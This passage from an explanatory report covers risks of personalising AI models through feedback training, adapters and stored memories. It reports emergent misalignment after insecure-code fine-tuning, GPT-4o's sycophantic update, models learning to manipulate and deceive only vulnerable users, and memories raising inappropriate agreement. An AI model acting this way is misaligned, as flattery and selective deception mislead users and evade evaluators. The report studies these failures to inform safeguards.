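SDPO trains on the user's next message, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". Users could reward evasive or rule-breaking answers over many interactions and gradually move the model towards them. This might not take long, since a model trained with SDPO learned a simulated user's style within 50 interactions. The researchers suggest, only as a possibility, adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's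 message so that the model could discount harmful feedback.

A written instruction to hide bad news can also do harm, but it doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever training it received to refuse harmful requests and to put the developer's rules above the user's. Training in a correction can weaken those protections. The developer can also scan a memory for instructions to deceive clients, whereas finding the same habit in an adapter requires a test that triggers it.

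Training on one bad habit can also produce others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This is called emergent misalignment, because broad misbehaviour emerges from narrow training. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It therefore seems to depend on what the training implied about the assistant's intentions as well as on the code.

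The small size of a personal adapter doesn't rule this out. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found broad misbehaviour with a rank-32 LoRA adapter but not with full fine-tuning. Among the adapters, the effect depended on the rank and the learning rate. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), earlier researchers had produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, which is smaller than the rank-8 adapters often used for personalisation. The paper also questions how robust the phenomenon is, and the different results from adapters and full fine-tuning in the Qwen experiment suggest that it depends heavily on the training method.

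These experiments used data chosen to be harmful, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary corrections would have this effect. Training an adapter to write "USD" is very unlikely to make an assistant malicious. The risk is more plausible if the user is teaching the assistant to mislead clients, since that is closer to secretly writing unsafe code. Developers who offer personal adapters should test each one on unrelated questions as well as on its intended corrections. They could do this automatically after every update and restore the previous adapter if the results got worse.

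### Learning to win approval

The best-known case of an assistant learning to please users came from a change to the weights that all users shared. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

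OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also saw cases where a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory generally did so. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

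OpenAI's usual tests missed the update's sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

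The repair shows that instructions can be changed faster than weights. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this only because it still had that version, and the developer of a personal adapter would need to keep old versions too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a more extreme version of this behaviour in models trained on the approval of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users who responded well to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An average score could easily miss a problem that affects so few users.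 Extra safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

Later work suggests that people don't simply reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The difference was often largest when the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't sycophancy.

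The instructions given to AI judges can also lead models to agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that either emphasised or suppressed each value. The models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, emphasis sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

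This matters for any system that trains on feedback through a judge. An analyst who asks for a more supportive tone wants kinder wording, but a poorly written scoring rule could also reward the assistant for accepting wrong figures. Training on one person's reactions could make this worse, as it did in the study where models learned from polite thanks for failed attempts. A shared model learns from many people, some of whom will object to flattery.

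### Whether stored profiles increase agreement

An assistant can become more agreeable without any training if it has the user's profile in its context. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers gave several models each person's conversations, or a memory profile based on them, and asked for advice on personal conflicts. An AI judge checked whether the answers acknowledged that the person asking had done anything wrong.

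Memory profiles raised excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama became 25% more agreeable when given the full conversations and 15% more agreeable when given invented conversations that weren't about the user, so part of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the context.

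A larger experiment separated these causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, each written for an invented person. When a one-paragraph profile of that person came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. It rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths and science slightly reduced agreement. Putting that conversation between the profile and the message cut the total increase to 2.4 points.

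The profile was in the system prompt, so this is also evidence about fixed instructions. A paragraph about the analyst might do more harm if the assistant reads it before every request than if it is stored in a memory that the assistant searches only when needed. The users were invented and the messages were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

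The effect can be much larger when the memory contains a mistaken belief that bears directly on the question. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. They then asked the model a related question. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's misconception favoured.

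| What the model had from the earlier conversation | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories for each moral question. The main problem seems to be that it mostly kept the user's side and left out the assistant's disagreement, which the model could see in the full conversation. With Mem0, sycophancy hardly changed when the researchers made the assistant more critical, but fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism.

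These results don't really conflict with the finding that profiles had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. That study used general profiles and open-ended advice, whereas Bensal and colleagues stored a relevant mistake and asked a question with a right answer. Stored memories also helped when the user's view was correct, changing 72–87% of the models' wrong moral answers to right ones.

With Mem0, a warning that memories might contain misconceptions cut sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the assistant's replies when creating memories cut it to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted memories with a short summary of both sides cut it to 12.8%. The last two changes also slightly improved accuracy on a separate memory test. But including the replies often made Mem0 record the assistant's objections as the user's views, and the summaries had no way to update old information.

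The most useful precaution for personalised corrections may be to separate how the user wants work done from what the user believes. "Use QRR for enterprise clients" is an instruction about what to report. "Beta's management is excellent" is an opinion that could bias the assistant's analysis, so it should stay out of the context when the user asks for an independent assessment. Pulipaka and colleagues also warn about storing memories of a user's expertise, because a model may defer to a user who claims expertise but is clearly wrong.

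The analyst may also misremember a correction. Hu and colleagues include cases where an assistant agrees that it has a memory that doesn't exist. If the analyst writes, "As I told you, small businesses get QRR too", the assistant should check the stored rule before agreeing.

Reading the memory won't always reveal this kind of sycophancy, because the entry may accurately record what the user thinks. Asking an important question with and without the memory and comparing the answers is more informative. Developers can run the same test on an adapter by switching it off. If a shared model has learned to flatter everyone, users can't make this comparison unless the developer keeps an unaffected older version available.
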